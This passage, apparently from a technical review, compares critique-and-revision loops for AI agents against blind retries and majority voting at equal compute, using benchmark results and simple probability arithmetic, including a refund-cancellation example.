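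No study meets all five conditions. The studies that control computation carefully are mostly about single questions, where the critic's authority hardly comes up, and those that vary the authority don't control computation. Park and Choi gave their evaluators different information on purpose, so their "No" isn't a flaw. In August 2026, *Loop Engineering* (2026) still listed a comparison of agent loops with and without independent verification as future work.

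A comparison on an equal budget can still be misleading if the baseline's answer is chosen with the same scores used to judge it. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) scored research ideas written by agents. A closed loop raised the average score from 5.31 to 5.55, while the best of three independent runs, on about the same budget, scored 6.10. But the harness picked the best run using the same critic scores that the study reports. The highest of three noisy scores is higher on average than a single score, even if the ideas are equally good. The study therefore treats 6.10 as an upper bound and doesn't recommend best-of-three selection for real use. The comparison still shows that the loop's gain of 0.24 is too small to credit to its design.

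### Where the gains hold up

A little arithmetic explains much of the pattern. Suppose that an attempt has failed a reliable check and that a critique costs as much as an attempt. The harness can spend two calls on two more blind attempts, or on one critique and one informed attempt. If a blind attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently each time, and an informed one with probability *q′*, the critique is the better choice when

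q′ > 1 − (1 − q)²

For *q* = 0.7, the critique has to raise the chance of success above 91 percent, which few critiques could do. For *q* = 0.1, it only has to raise it above 19 percent. Critiques should therefore beat retrying mainly on tasks where the agent keeps failing in the same way and the critique contains something the agent lacks. That fits the ALFWorld baseline, which got stuck after six or seven attempts, and the short exercises in HumanEval, where retrying was enough.

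The most consistent gains come from feedback that includes outside information, such as the grading rubric that one critic could see in the experiments by Yen and colleagues. Test results also provide outside information, but the baseline can often use them too, so the written critique has to add something beyond the fact that a test failed.

The gains from a model's critique of its own work mostly disappear on mathematics and factual questions. Answers there are either right or wrong, so a revision can spoil a correct answer as well as fix a wrong one, and voting is an alternative that needs little computation. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) presents a theory in which reflection does help with reasoning if the model can find its early mistakes. In a test with one planted error per solution, Qwen3-4B often identified the step with the error, but the solutions were simple chains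 of arithmetic and equations.

It is harder to tell whether critique loops do better on open-ended writing. A reply to a customer can improve in many small ways, which gives a critique more to work with. Voting isn't possible because no two replies are the same, so the realistic comparison is with a draft picked at random or by a judge. Self-Refine reported its largest gains on tasks like this, but those gains depend on the judges' tastes, and none of these studies has repeated them with current models and equal computation.

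Voting would do harm in the refund case. If an actor wrongly cancels the gold member's booking 90 percent of the time, a majority vote of three attempts would cancel it 97 percent of the time. A check against the database could block each forbidden cancellation, and five attempts without a critique would then include at least one correct refusal 41 percent of the time. If a critique that mentions the missing insurance raised the chance of a refusal to 50 percent per attempt, two attempts with the critique would include at least one refusal 75 percent of the time, using four calls instead of five.
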